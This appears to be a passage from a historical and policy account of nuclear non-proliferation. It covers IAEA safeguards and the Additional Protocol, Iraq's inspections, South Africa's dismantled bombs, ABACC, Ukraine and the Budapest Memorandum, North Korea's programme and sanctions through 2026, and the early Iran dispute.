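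Article 6 lets inspectors look around, take samples and use radiation detectors. Under Article 7, a state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets and sensitive technology, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Article 9 lets inspectors sample air, water or soil across a wide area, but only after the board has approved the method.

Under Articles 11 and 12, a state has three months to object to a new inspector and must issue visas valid for repeated visits over at least a year. The visa rule matters because two hours' notice is of little use if the inspector has to apply for a visa first.

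The Protocol still gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq after 1991. They cannot search buildings at will, and states do not have to declare work on a bomb's non-nuclear parts, which was much of what Iraq did at Al Atheer.

The larger weakness is that the Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela, had only the safeguards agreement in force. Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran applied one for a time without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021.

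Not all of these states are hiding something. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards, Hiroshima for Peace reports, and many non-nuclear states resent new duties while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. South Africa, which has a Protocol, wants every state to adopt one but agrees that it should stay voluntary. But a government planning to cheat can give the same reasons as Brazil for refusing.

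### Looking at the whole state

The older system allocated inspections by how much nuclear material and how many plants a state had, so Germany and Japan got many visits and Iraq got few. Under the state-level approach, which the IAEA developed from the early 2000s, analysts consider the country as a whole. They work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how quickly it could complete each route, and direct inspections to the steps that matter most. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with an Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and cut some routine visits.

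Russia and several other governments objected to the IAEA's state-level approach, especially between 2012 and 2014. They feared that the agency would treat similar states differently and rely on intelligence from Western countries. The IAEA replied that it would use objective factors and assess all information independently. Some of the worry is justified, since outsiders cannot check the analysis and intelligence can be wrong or planted. But when the agency treated every state alike, its inspectors counted fuel in Germany while Iraq built its enrichment plant at Tarmiya undetected.

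### The inspections of 2002–03

By the time inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, they had dismantled its nuclear programme. According to a text published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA concluded that it had removed all weapon-usable nuclear material and destroyed or disabled every plant that could make a significant amount more. Iraq still had its scientists, and for four years nobody could check what they were doing. Albright, a former inspector in Iraq, wrote in October 2002 that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress towards a bomb.

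Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution, with the right to enter any site immediately. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, while a UN team under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The American government had two main pieces of evidence for a nuclear weapons programme. One was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which American officials said were for centrifuges but the IAEA found were more likely for ordinary rockets. The other was documents about a uranium purchase from Niger, which the agency judged to be forgeries.

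On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had missed Iraq's activities before. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

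Cheney was right about the agency's record in the 1980s, but its inspectors then had seen only a quarter of one site, by appointment. Their successors could go anywhere and already knew the programme's buildings, suppliers and staff. A nuclear programme was also hard to hide, since enrichment on a useful scale needs large plants and imported equipment. Blix's team had a harder job because its search included biological weapons, and a stock of germs can fit in a refrigerator.

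The findings strengthened the governments that opposed the war, and the United States and Britain failed to win the Security Council's approval for it, but the findings did not change Washington's decision to invade. Iraq had readmitted inspectors largely because it feared an American attack, and by the time they could report, the troops were already in place.

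## States that gave up weapons or programmes, 1989–1996

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and had already dismantled them. No other country has made its own bombs and then given them up. In the same few years Argentina and Brazil, which had never built a bomb, began inspecting each other's nuclear plants, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia. All six countries had joined the NPT by 1998, but usually late in the process, so their decisions cannot simply be credited to the treaty.

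### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining. Accounts differ on when the work became military. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which draws on official documents and interviews, says the prime minister approved a limited deterrent in 1974. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, says the aim was peaceful until about 1977.

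The date matters because Stumpf thinks American pressure pushed South Africa towards the bomb. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's safeguarded research reactor and kept the money already paid for the fuel. It later also withheld uranium for the country's first nuclear power station. If the IAEA's date is right, the government had chosen a deterrent two years before the first of these measures, so the measures may have hardened its policy but did not cause it.

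In August 1977 the superpowers discovered, apparently from satellite images, that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. Under pressure from them, South Africa abandoned the site but kept the programme. It finished its first complete device in November 1979 and had six by 1989. Stumpf puts the total cost at about $200 million over ten years.

South Africa's government had no plan to use its bombs in battle. Under a three-stage strategy approved in 1978, it would at first neither confirm nor deny having them. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power about them. If that brought no help, it would reveal the bombs publicly or test one. It never went beyond the first stage.

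South Africa's nuclear weapons were meant to counter the Soviet bloc, whose Cuban allies eventually had 50,000 troops in Angola. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw them. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, approved dismantling the weapons in principle in November, and ordered it in writing on 26 February 1990, two weeks after Nelson Mandela left prison. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the bomb uranium left the weapons complex eight weeks later, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

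### Checking a stockpile after the fact

South Africa's first report to the IAEA, in October 1991, listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium but didn't mention weapons. The NPT did not require South Africa to mention them, because a new member's obligations start on the day it joins. Inspectors were suspicious because the research reactor could not have needed so much highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the list was complete, which meant working out how much of the material South Africa had ever made.

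The inspectors first tried their usual material balance, covering all the uranium-235 that had passed through the enrichment plant since it opened. But Stumpf says the leftover depleted uranium, stored in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 in total than the bomb material, and nobody had measured it accurately because it was nearly worthless. If, for example, the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, measured to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty would be 50 kilograms, twice the IAEA's figure for one weapon. In September 1992 the agency reported "apparent discrepancies" in the balance.

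They then calculated how much the plant could have produced. They could do this only because its staff had broken their own rules and kept 15 years of operating records. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, one of the inspectors recalls reconstructing those years with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, tested samples of the paper and ink and confirmed the records' dates. The same inspector had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them.

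By September 1993, after 22 missions, the IAEA had found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The discrepancy between the two amounts had shrunk to the size of ordinary measurement error.

After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors also had to confirm that the bombs were gone. They compared records of uranium sent to the weapons complex with records of uranium that came back. They matched serial numbers on surviving parts to the logbook for each bomb. In July 1993 they watched South African workers fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and concrete.

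South Africa's disclosure was incomplete. It had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before the announcement, and it had no dismantling records for the first device and no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. It also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution, or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. It did let inspectors go wherever they asked.

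Kelley, an American weapons engineer, investigated South Africa's bombs for the IAEA. His first lesson in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) is that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. But in the late 1990s the IAEA itself lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, it shredded them.

The agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A hidden seventh bomb was never strictly impossible, but 15 years of convincing plant records showed no opportunity to make the uranium for one. The method depended on good plant records and a government that wanted inspectors to succeed. South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under safeguards, for making medical isotopes.

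### Why South Africa disarmed

The bombs were cheap, so South Africa did not give them up to save money. Stumpf says that once the external threat had gone, the bombs were superfluous and could become a liability. He also says the government had seen no point in joining the NPT while apartheid lasted, because other countries would have kept shunning South Africa anyway. Many people have suspected that the white government did not want to leave the bomb to a black successor. The timing fits all of these explanations.

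*A theory of nuclear disarmament*, an academic article that compares cases of renunciation, gives more weight to ideas. It notes that scholars disagree about the importance of the fading threat, and points to the foreign ministry's hope that South Africa would become "a respected member of the international community". The NPT mattered because it offered a practical way to pursue that hope. The government had lied about its bombs for a decade, so it could not regain trust just by announcing that they were gone. By joining the treaty, it could bring in inspectors and reopen nuclear trade. The treaty gave de Klerk a good way to disarm, but he had other reasons for wanting to do so.

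### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals under military rule. Both were working on uranium enrichment outside safeguards, and both rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Relations were already improving when Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and it informed Brazil before making the announcement.

Civilians took power in Argentina in December 1983 and in Brazil in March 1985. The two presidents set up a joint nuclear working group, and in 1987 and 1988 they showed each other their once-secret enrichment plants. In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft that the military had dug at an air base, apparently for a nuclear test.

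In July 1991, Brazil and Argentina agreed to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, using much the same accounts, seals and cameras as the IAEA. Because the two governments could agree to overlook each other's cheating, both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that December, which put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards too. The IAEA works alongside ABACC but must reach its own conclusions.

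Argentina joined the NPT only in February 1995, two months before the conference that extended it indefinitely, and Brazil waited until 1998. By then both had accepted the treaty's main restrictions for years, so joining it cannot have caused their change of course. The end of military rule and of the rivalry between them explain more. Both countries also had heavy foreign debts and wanted trade and investment. That fits the work of the political scientist Etel Solingen, reviewed in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010). She finds that governments that want to open their economies are less likely to pursue the bomb, and that the lack of a great-power protector played no part in Argentina's or Brazil's decision.

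The wider regime helped. The IAEA supplied the inspection methods, and exporters increasingly refused to sell nuclear technology to countries without full safeguards. But the two governments first built trust by inviting each other into their nuclear facilities, and neither had to accept a treaty it had denounced for twenty years.

### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four of the new states. Russia kept its own and eventually received the rest.

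| State | Long-range warheads inherited (approximate) | Joined the NPT | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 80 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

Ukraine claimed administrative control of the forces on its territory, but Moscow held the launch codes. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* argues that the new states could have broken the codes in time, and points out that Belarus and Ukraine also had many short-range weapons that needed no codes. But Russia had removed those by May 1992, before the serious bargaining over the long-range weapons. Even if they had broken the codes, these states could not have maintained the warheads, as Ford notes.

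Potter, who studied all three decisions, concludes that the NPT was only a secondary factor. Belarus hardly bargained. Its leader, the physicist Stanislav Shushkevich, thought nuclear weapons were immoral and unnecessary.

Kazakhstan was in less of a hurry to give up its weapons, because its leaders knew they could bargain with them. The United States persuaded them that their civilian nuclear industry depended on disarming. Public feeling also counted against the weapons, since the Soviet Union had tested bombs in Kazakhstan for forty years and a protest movement against the tests had helped to weaken Soviet rule there. In 1994 the United States also secretly flew out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20 weapons.

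Ukraine bargained hardest. Washington at first insisted on disarmament before it would discuss much else. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), the Clinton administration reviewed this policy in the spring of 1993, offered Ukraine a broader partnership and began to mediate between Kyiv and Moscow. In January 1994 the three presidents signed a deal under which Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for dismantling. Ukraine's parliament ratified the NPT that November.

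In Potter's account, Ukraine's leaders worried most about economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, which nuclear weapons would not have helped with, and less about a foreign attack. They also knew they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the weapons. One Ukrainian official called disarmament "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". Ukraine wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly for the foreign support and acceptance that membership would bring.

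### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus and Kazakhstan received matching documents. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* lists the commitments. The three powers would:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
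- refrain from using force or economic coercion against it;
- never use nuclear weapons against it;
- call on the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression;
- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

This summary slightly overstates the promises made to Ukraine. The promise to go to the UN Security Council covers only aggression in which nuclear weapons are used or threatened, and the promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine does not apply if Ukraine joins a nuclear power in an attack.

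None of the signatories promised to defend Ukraine. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but the United States would offer only "assurances", because it used the stronger word for its commitments to allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are as authoritative as the English one, use a word that normally means "guarantees". The confusion has lasted, and Polskie Radio (2025) described the memorandum as an exchange of weapons for security guarantees. The memorandum took effect on signature, without a vote in the US Senate, and set no penalty for breaking it.

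Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and again in 2022 with a full-scale invasion. Russian officials have claimed that their only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons, which the text plainly contradicts. Britain and the United States kept their promises, which were very limited. The weapons they have since sent Ukraine go well beyond what the memorandum required.

### Did Ukraine make a mistake?

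Since 2022 many people have concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. Ukraine gave them up and accepted Russia's promise to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably protect Ukraine from Russia. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm. A Ukrainian deterrent was plausible, since Ukraine had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles and had skilled engineers and plenty of nuclear material inside the warheads.

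Ukraine did not have a working deterrent that it could simply keep. It would have had to break or replace Moscow's controls and then build an industry to service the warheads, because the Soviet warhead factories were in Russia. This would have taken years, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before the work was finished.

Ukraine could hardly have afforded to keep a nuclear arsenal. Prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993, and the economy shrank by more than a fifth in 1994. The country depended on Russia for gas and reactor fuel and on Western governments for loans. Russia and those governments agreed on few things as firmly as on Ukraine's nuclear disarmament, so Ukraine would probably have faced both Russian pressure and Western sanctions if it had kept the weapons.

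If Ukraine had emerged from the 1990s with usable nuclear weapons, Russia would probably have been more cautious in 2014 and 2022. Even then the protection might have been incomplete, since Ukrainian troops invaded part of nuclear-armed Russia in August 2024. Ukraine's chance of acquiring a usable arsenal looks poor, and leaders who judged it too small in 1994 were not naive. It is fairer to criticise them for accepting too little in return, since they might have held out for more money or conventional weapons. But a real security guarantee would have required an alliance with the United States, which in 1994 was not yet offering NATO membership even to Poland.

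## North Korea: from treaty member to nuclear-armed state, 1985–2026

While South Africa and Ukraine were giving up nuclear weapons, North Korea was hiding plutonium from inspectors. It is the only country that has joined the NPT, announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. It joined on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors (which never arrived). The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, and it took more than six years. In that time it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, and began building a large reprocessing plant there, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. (DPRK stands for the country's official name, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea.)

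The safeguards agreement finally took effect on 10 April 1992. By then the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two Koreas had promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

### How inspectors caught the false declaration

North Korea's first report to the IAEA, in May 1992, contained "some surprises", according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from a history of the agency. The report listed the small reactor, two much larger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really the reprocessing plant. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single run of the plant in 1990.

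Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from making it. Laboratories can tell when plutonium was last reprocessed because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium after one year and about 9 per cent after two. Material from a single reprocessing run should give the same date, but these samples pointed to runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

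The mix of plutonium isotopes gave a second check. It depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mix. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) called North Korea's plutonium and waste "mutually inconsistent".

So North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but the samples could not show whether the hidden amount was grams or kilograms. The IAEA hoped to find out from stored waste. American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared and had disguised with trees. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one of them, a one-storey building under military control, and later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military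 and that the agency had relied on another country's information.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which voted on 11 May to ask the country to comply but threatened no penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend the withdrawal.

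In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel, and in doing so destroyed the best remaining evidence. Rods that had been there since 1986 would contain more fission products than later replacements, so measuring selected rods could have shown whether North Korea had already removed an earlier load. But inspectors needed to know where in the core each rod had been, and the operators unloaded them quickly and in no usable order. When almost half the fuel was out, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, warned that the opportunity would be "lost within days", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

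### The deal of 1994

The unloaded fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In June the United States proposed sanctions at the Security Council, and North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and returned with an offer from North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, to stop refuelling the reactor and leave the fuel unprocessed. Kim died weeks later, but the talks continued, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

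| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and stores the unloaded fuel | Supply heavy fuel oil, ease trade restrictions and begin work on two modern power reactors |
| When much of the reactor project is complete | Lets the IAEA check its full plutonium history | Deliver the key nuclear components |
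| When both reactors are complete (target 2003) | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants | Have supplied 2,000 megawatts of generating capacity |

The new reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea would pay more than half. The reactors would need imported fuel, which would give the suppliers some leverage.

American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it had promised never to do. The IAEA disliked having to wait at least five years to inspect the waste stores. But Fischer found that nobody offered a credible alternative. In his account, Washington decided it could accept uncertainty about the old plutonium if it could stop North Korea from making more. That was sensible, because the hidden plutonium was probably enough for one or two bombs, while one of the unfinished reactors, due in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms every year.

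### Uranium ends the freeze

The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but other parts of the deal fell behind schedule. The consortium building the reactors did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Fuel oil often arrived late because the US Congress was reluctant to pay for it. North Korea, meanwhile, had been buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network.

In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret enrichment programme. His delegation understood them to admit it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out its agreement with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants, and to staying in the NPT under safeguards. A secret enrichment programme was therefore a serious breach, even though the plutonium plants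 were still frozen.

The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and disabled the agency's seals and cameras, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) describes. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to break the deal.

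### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of this in 1993, before it suspended its withdrawal.

Many governments and lawyers rejected this argument. The treaty does not provide for suspending a notice, so the 1993 notice had arguably lapsed when North Korea agreed not to carry it out. The "extraordinary events" that a departing state must explain were also different in 2003. On this view, North Korea needed to give a new notice and remained bound by the treaty until at least 10 April.

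The three months mattered because a state's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its NPT membership. In that period North Korea restarted its reactor without inspectors, which breached that agreement if it was still a member. NPT members have never ruled on whether North Korea had left, partly because ruling that it had would look like acceptance. The usual count of 191 parties still includes it. The EU (2026) insists that North Korea return to compliance with the treaty. North Korea's diplomats responded to similar demands in 2025 by saying that it "exists outside the NPT", according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

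The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April but took no action. Article X of the treaty entitles members to leave, so the Council could not easily punish North Korea for leaving. It could have treated the weapons programme as a threat to peace under the UN Charter, but China and Russia opposed sanctions and could veto them. The United States was fighting in Iraq and wanted China to host talks with North Korea.

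In 2009 the Council declared in Resolution 1887 that a state which leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also endorsed suppliers' efforts to reclaim nuclear goods from states that leave. Neither step creates an automatic penalty. North Korea had also built its key plants itself, so suppliers could not have reclaimed them.

### The reactor in the Syrian desert

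On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the United States released photographs taken inside the building that showed a nearly finished reactor closely resembling the one at Yongbyon. American officials said North Korea had helped build it and that North Korea's nuclear cooperation with Syria had probably begun as early as 1997, when North Korea was still an NPT member and subject to the plutonium freeze.

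Syria, also an NPT member, had not told the IAEA about the building. It cleared the site before inspectors came in June 2008, but they still found particles of processed uranium. Syria maintained that it had been an ordinary military building. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

North Korea faced few consequences for its part in Syria's project. The month after the raid, it promised not to transfer nuclear technology, as part of a new disarmament deal that the United States chose to keep pursuing. The raid ended Syria's project. Inspectors had missed the project, and they had few means of finding an undeclared site in a country with no Additional Protocol in force.

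### Was the 1994 deal thrown away?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework point to the plutonium it kept North Korea from producing. If the reactor due in 1995 had run from 1996 to 2002, it could have produced about 280 to 350 kilograms, enough for at least 35 weapons by the IAEA's measure, though it might have been finished late or worked badly. North Korea never completed that reactor or the larger one, even after the deal collapsed, so the freeze had a lasting effect on the size of the arsenal.

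Critics think North Korea would have cheated under any deal. It lied in its first declaration, bought enrichment technology while receiving American oil and helped Syria build a reactor. This makes it hard to believe that the North would have dismantled everything in 2003. A more generous explanation is that it was keeping an alternative in case the Americans didn't deliver, and they were slow to do so. Anderson and colleagues argue that deals of this kind depend on an expectation that later American governments will honour them. The Agreed Framework never had that expectation behind it, since its Republican opponents won control of Congress within weeks of its signature.

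Both sides have a point, because the deal could slow the programme without ending it. But Washington's decision in 2002 is hard to defend on either reading, because the United States could have confronted North Korea over uranium while keeping the plutonium under seal. North Korea's enrichment programme was still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, while the stored fuel rods were ready for reprocessing. North Korea reprocessed them within months of the freeze ending. Outsiders first saw a working enrichment plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges.

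### Six tests and ten resolutions

In 2005, during talks among six countries, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. It conducted its first nuclear test a year later. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another deal, but the deal broke down over verification, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009.

| Test | UN resolution that followed | Main new measures |
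|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, and on selling the North luxury goods |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | Ban on all arms exports, and wider cargo searches |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | Restrictions on banking and cash transfers |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | Compulsory cargo inspections, and limits on coal and iron exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | Yearly cap on coal exports |
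| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports, cap on refined oil imports and ban on new foreign work permits |

The first explosion yielded less than 1 kiloton, while most estimates put the last above 100. Four more resolutions followed missile or rocket launches. The final one, in December 2017, tightened the oil cap and required every country to send North Korean workers home within two years.

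For the first ten years, the sanctions mostly targeted weapons, the people who bought parts for them and the money that paid for them. The Security Council began to restrict North Korea's main exports only in 2016, after the fourth nuclear test. These later sanctions hurt North Korea. At a summit with President Donald Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most of them. Trump wanted him to give up more, and the talks failed.

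### The arsenal in 2026

North Korea now gets far more of its bomb material from uranium than from plutonium. The old Yongbyon reactor still runs, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's figure for one weapon.

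Kim visited a new enrichment plant in June 2026 and said that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). The IAEA matched state media photographs to satellite images of a building under construction at Yongbyon and concluded that its two floors could hold up to 28 cascades, or chains of centrifuges.

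The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a London research group, that the known plants could together make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is enough for about 13 weapons by the IAEA's figure. This is an estimate of capacity, and nobody outside North Korea can measure how well the centrifuges work or how often they run. The size of the existing arsenal is also uncertain. Kristensen and Korda estimate about 60 warheads, while the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke in April of "a few dozen", according to Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026).

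Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November that an extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant, begun in mid-September, was externally complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). A light-water reactor at Yongbyon has been running since April, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

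### Sanctions without UN monitors

A UN panel of experts tracked sanctions evasion until 30 April 2024, when its mandate expired after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The UN's own sanctions committee still exists, but it had not appointed a chair for 2026 when Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out.

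The replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, has reported on three ways North Korea earns money or support:

- **Arms and troops.** North Korea supplied Russia with at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.
- **Theft.** Its hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from one cryptocurrency exchange, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.
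- **Labour.** Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad and earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025, nearly all of which the state takes, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*.

These figures are rough, as the wide range for workers shows. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) relies on open sources and information from the participating governments, and the team gave 35 countries a chance to respond before publication. The old UN panel had Russian and Chinese members, which slowed its work but made its findings harder to dismiss as Western claims.

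Russia voted for all ten sanctions resolutions. Its officials now call North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue", and the EU objects that this contradicts the NPT and those resolutions. Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea mentions nuclear energy. Grossi said in April that the IAEA had seen no evidence of Russian technology in North Korea's weapons programme, though he thought it too early for firm conclusions about the two countries' cooperation.

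China also voted for the sanctions but has long faced suspicion that it does not fully apply them, as The Independent's *South Korea calls for greater Chinese efforts to bring North Korea back* notes. The monitoring team estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China, and that about 10,000 more arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. China has more to fear from the collapse of the North Korean state than from a nuclear crisis next door. The sanctions depend heavily on China, North Korea's main trading partner, so they can raise the cost of the weapons programme but are unlikely to force Kim to choose between his weapons and his rule.

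A record number of countries backed a statement on North Korea at the NPT's 2026 review conference, according to Kaifu's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026), although negotiators removed mention of the country from the draft final text. In October, 11 countries and the EU called for continued enforcement of sanctions on North Korea. North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

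On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks* reports that their declaration did not mention Korea. Trump had suggested he might see Kim on the same trip, but he flew home without doing so and said they would meet "at some point", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to meet North Korea's Kim Jong-Un ‘at some point'*.

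## Iran: enrichment, agreement and war, 2002–2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and, unlike North Korea, has never announced that it was leaving. Its long dispute with the IAEA is about what a member may build and what it must show inspectors.

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building two nuclear plants. The one at Natanz was an underground enrichment plant with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. The other, near Arak, would produce heavy water for a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium.

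Iran said it had not yet been required to declare Natanz, and it was probably right on that narrow point, because its agreement with the IAEA still contained the old 180-day rule for new plants. The stricter rule that the agency introduced after Iraq applied to a state only once that state had accepted it, and Iran did not do so until February 2003.

But Iran had broken other rules. Inspectors learned in 2003 that it had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, used some to test centrifuges and separated a little plutonium in a Tehran laboratory. Their swipe samples also picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had arrived on second-hand parts. The parts had come from A. Q. Khan's network, and the agency later found that most of the particles were consistent with a Pakistani origin.

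Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003 while they negotiated. Iran signed an Additional Protocol that December and applied it without ratifying it. The IAEA's board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council while the talks continued. In August 2005 Iran resumed turning uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges use. The board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement the next month and reported it to the Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol.

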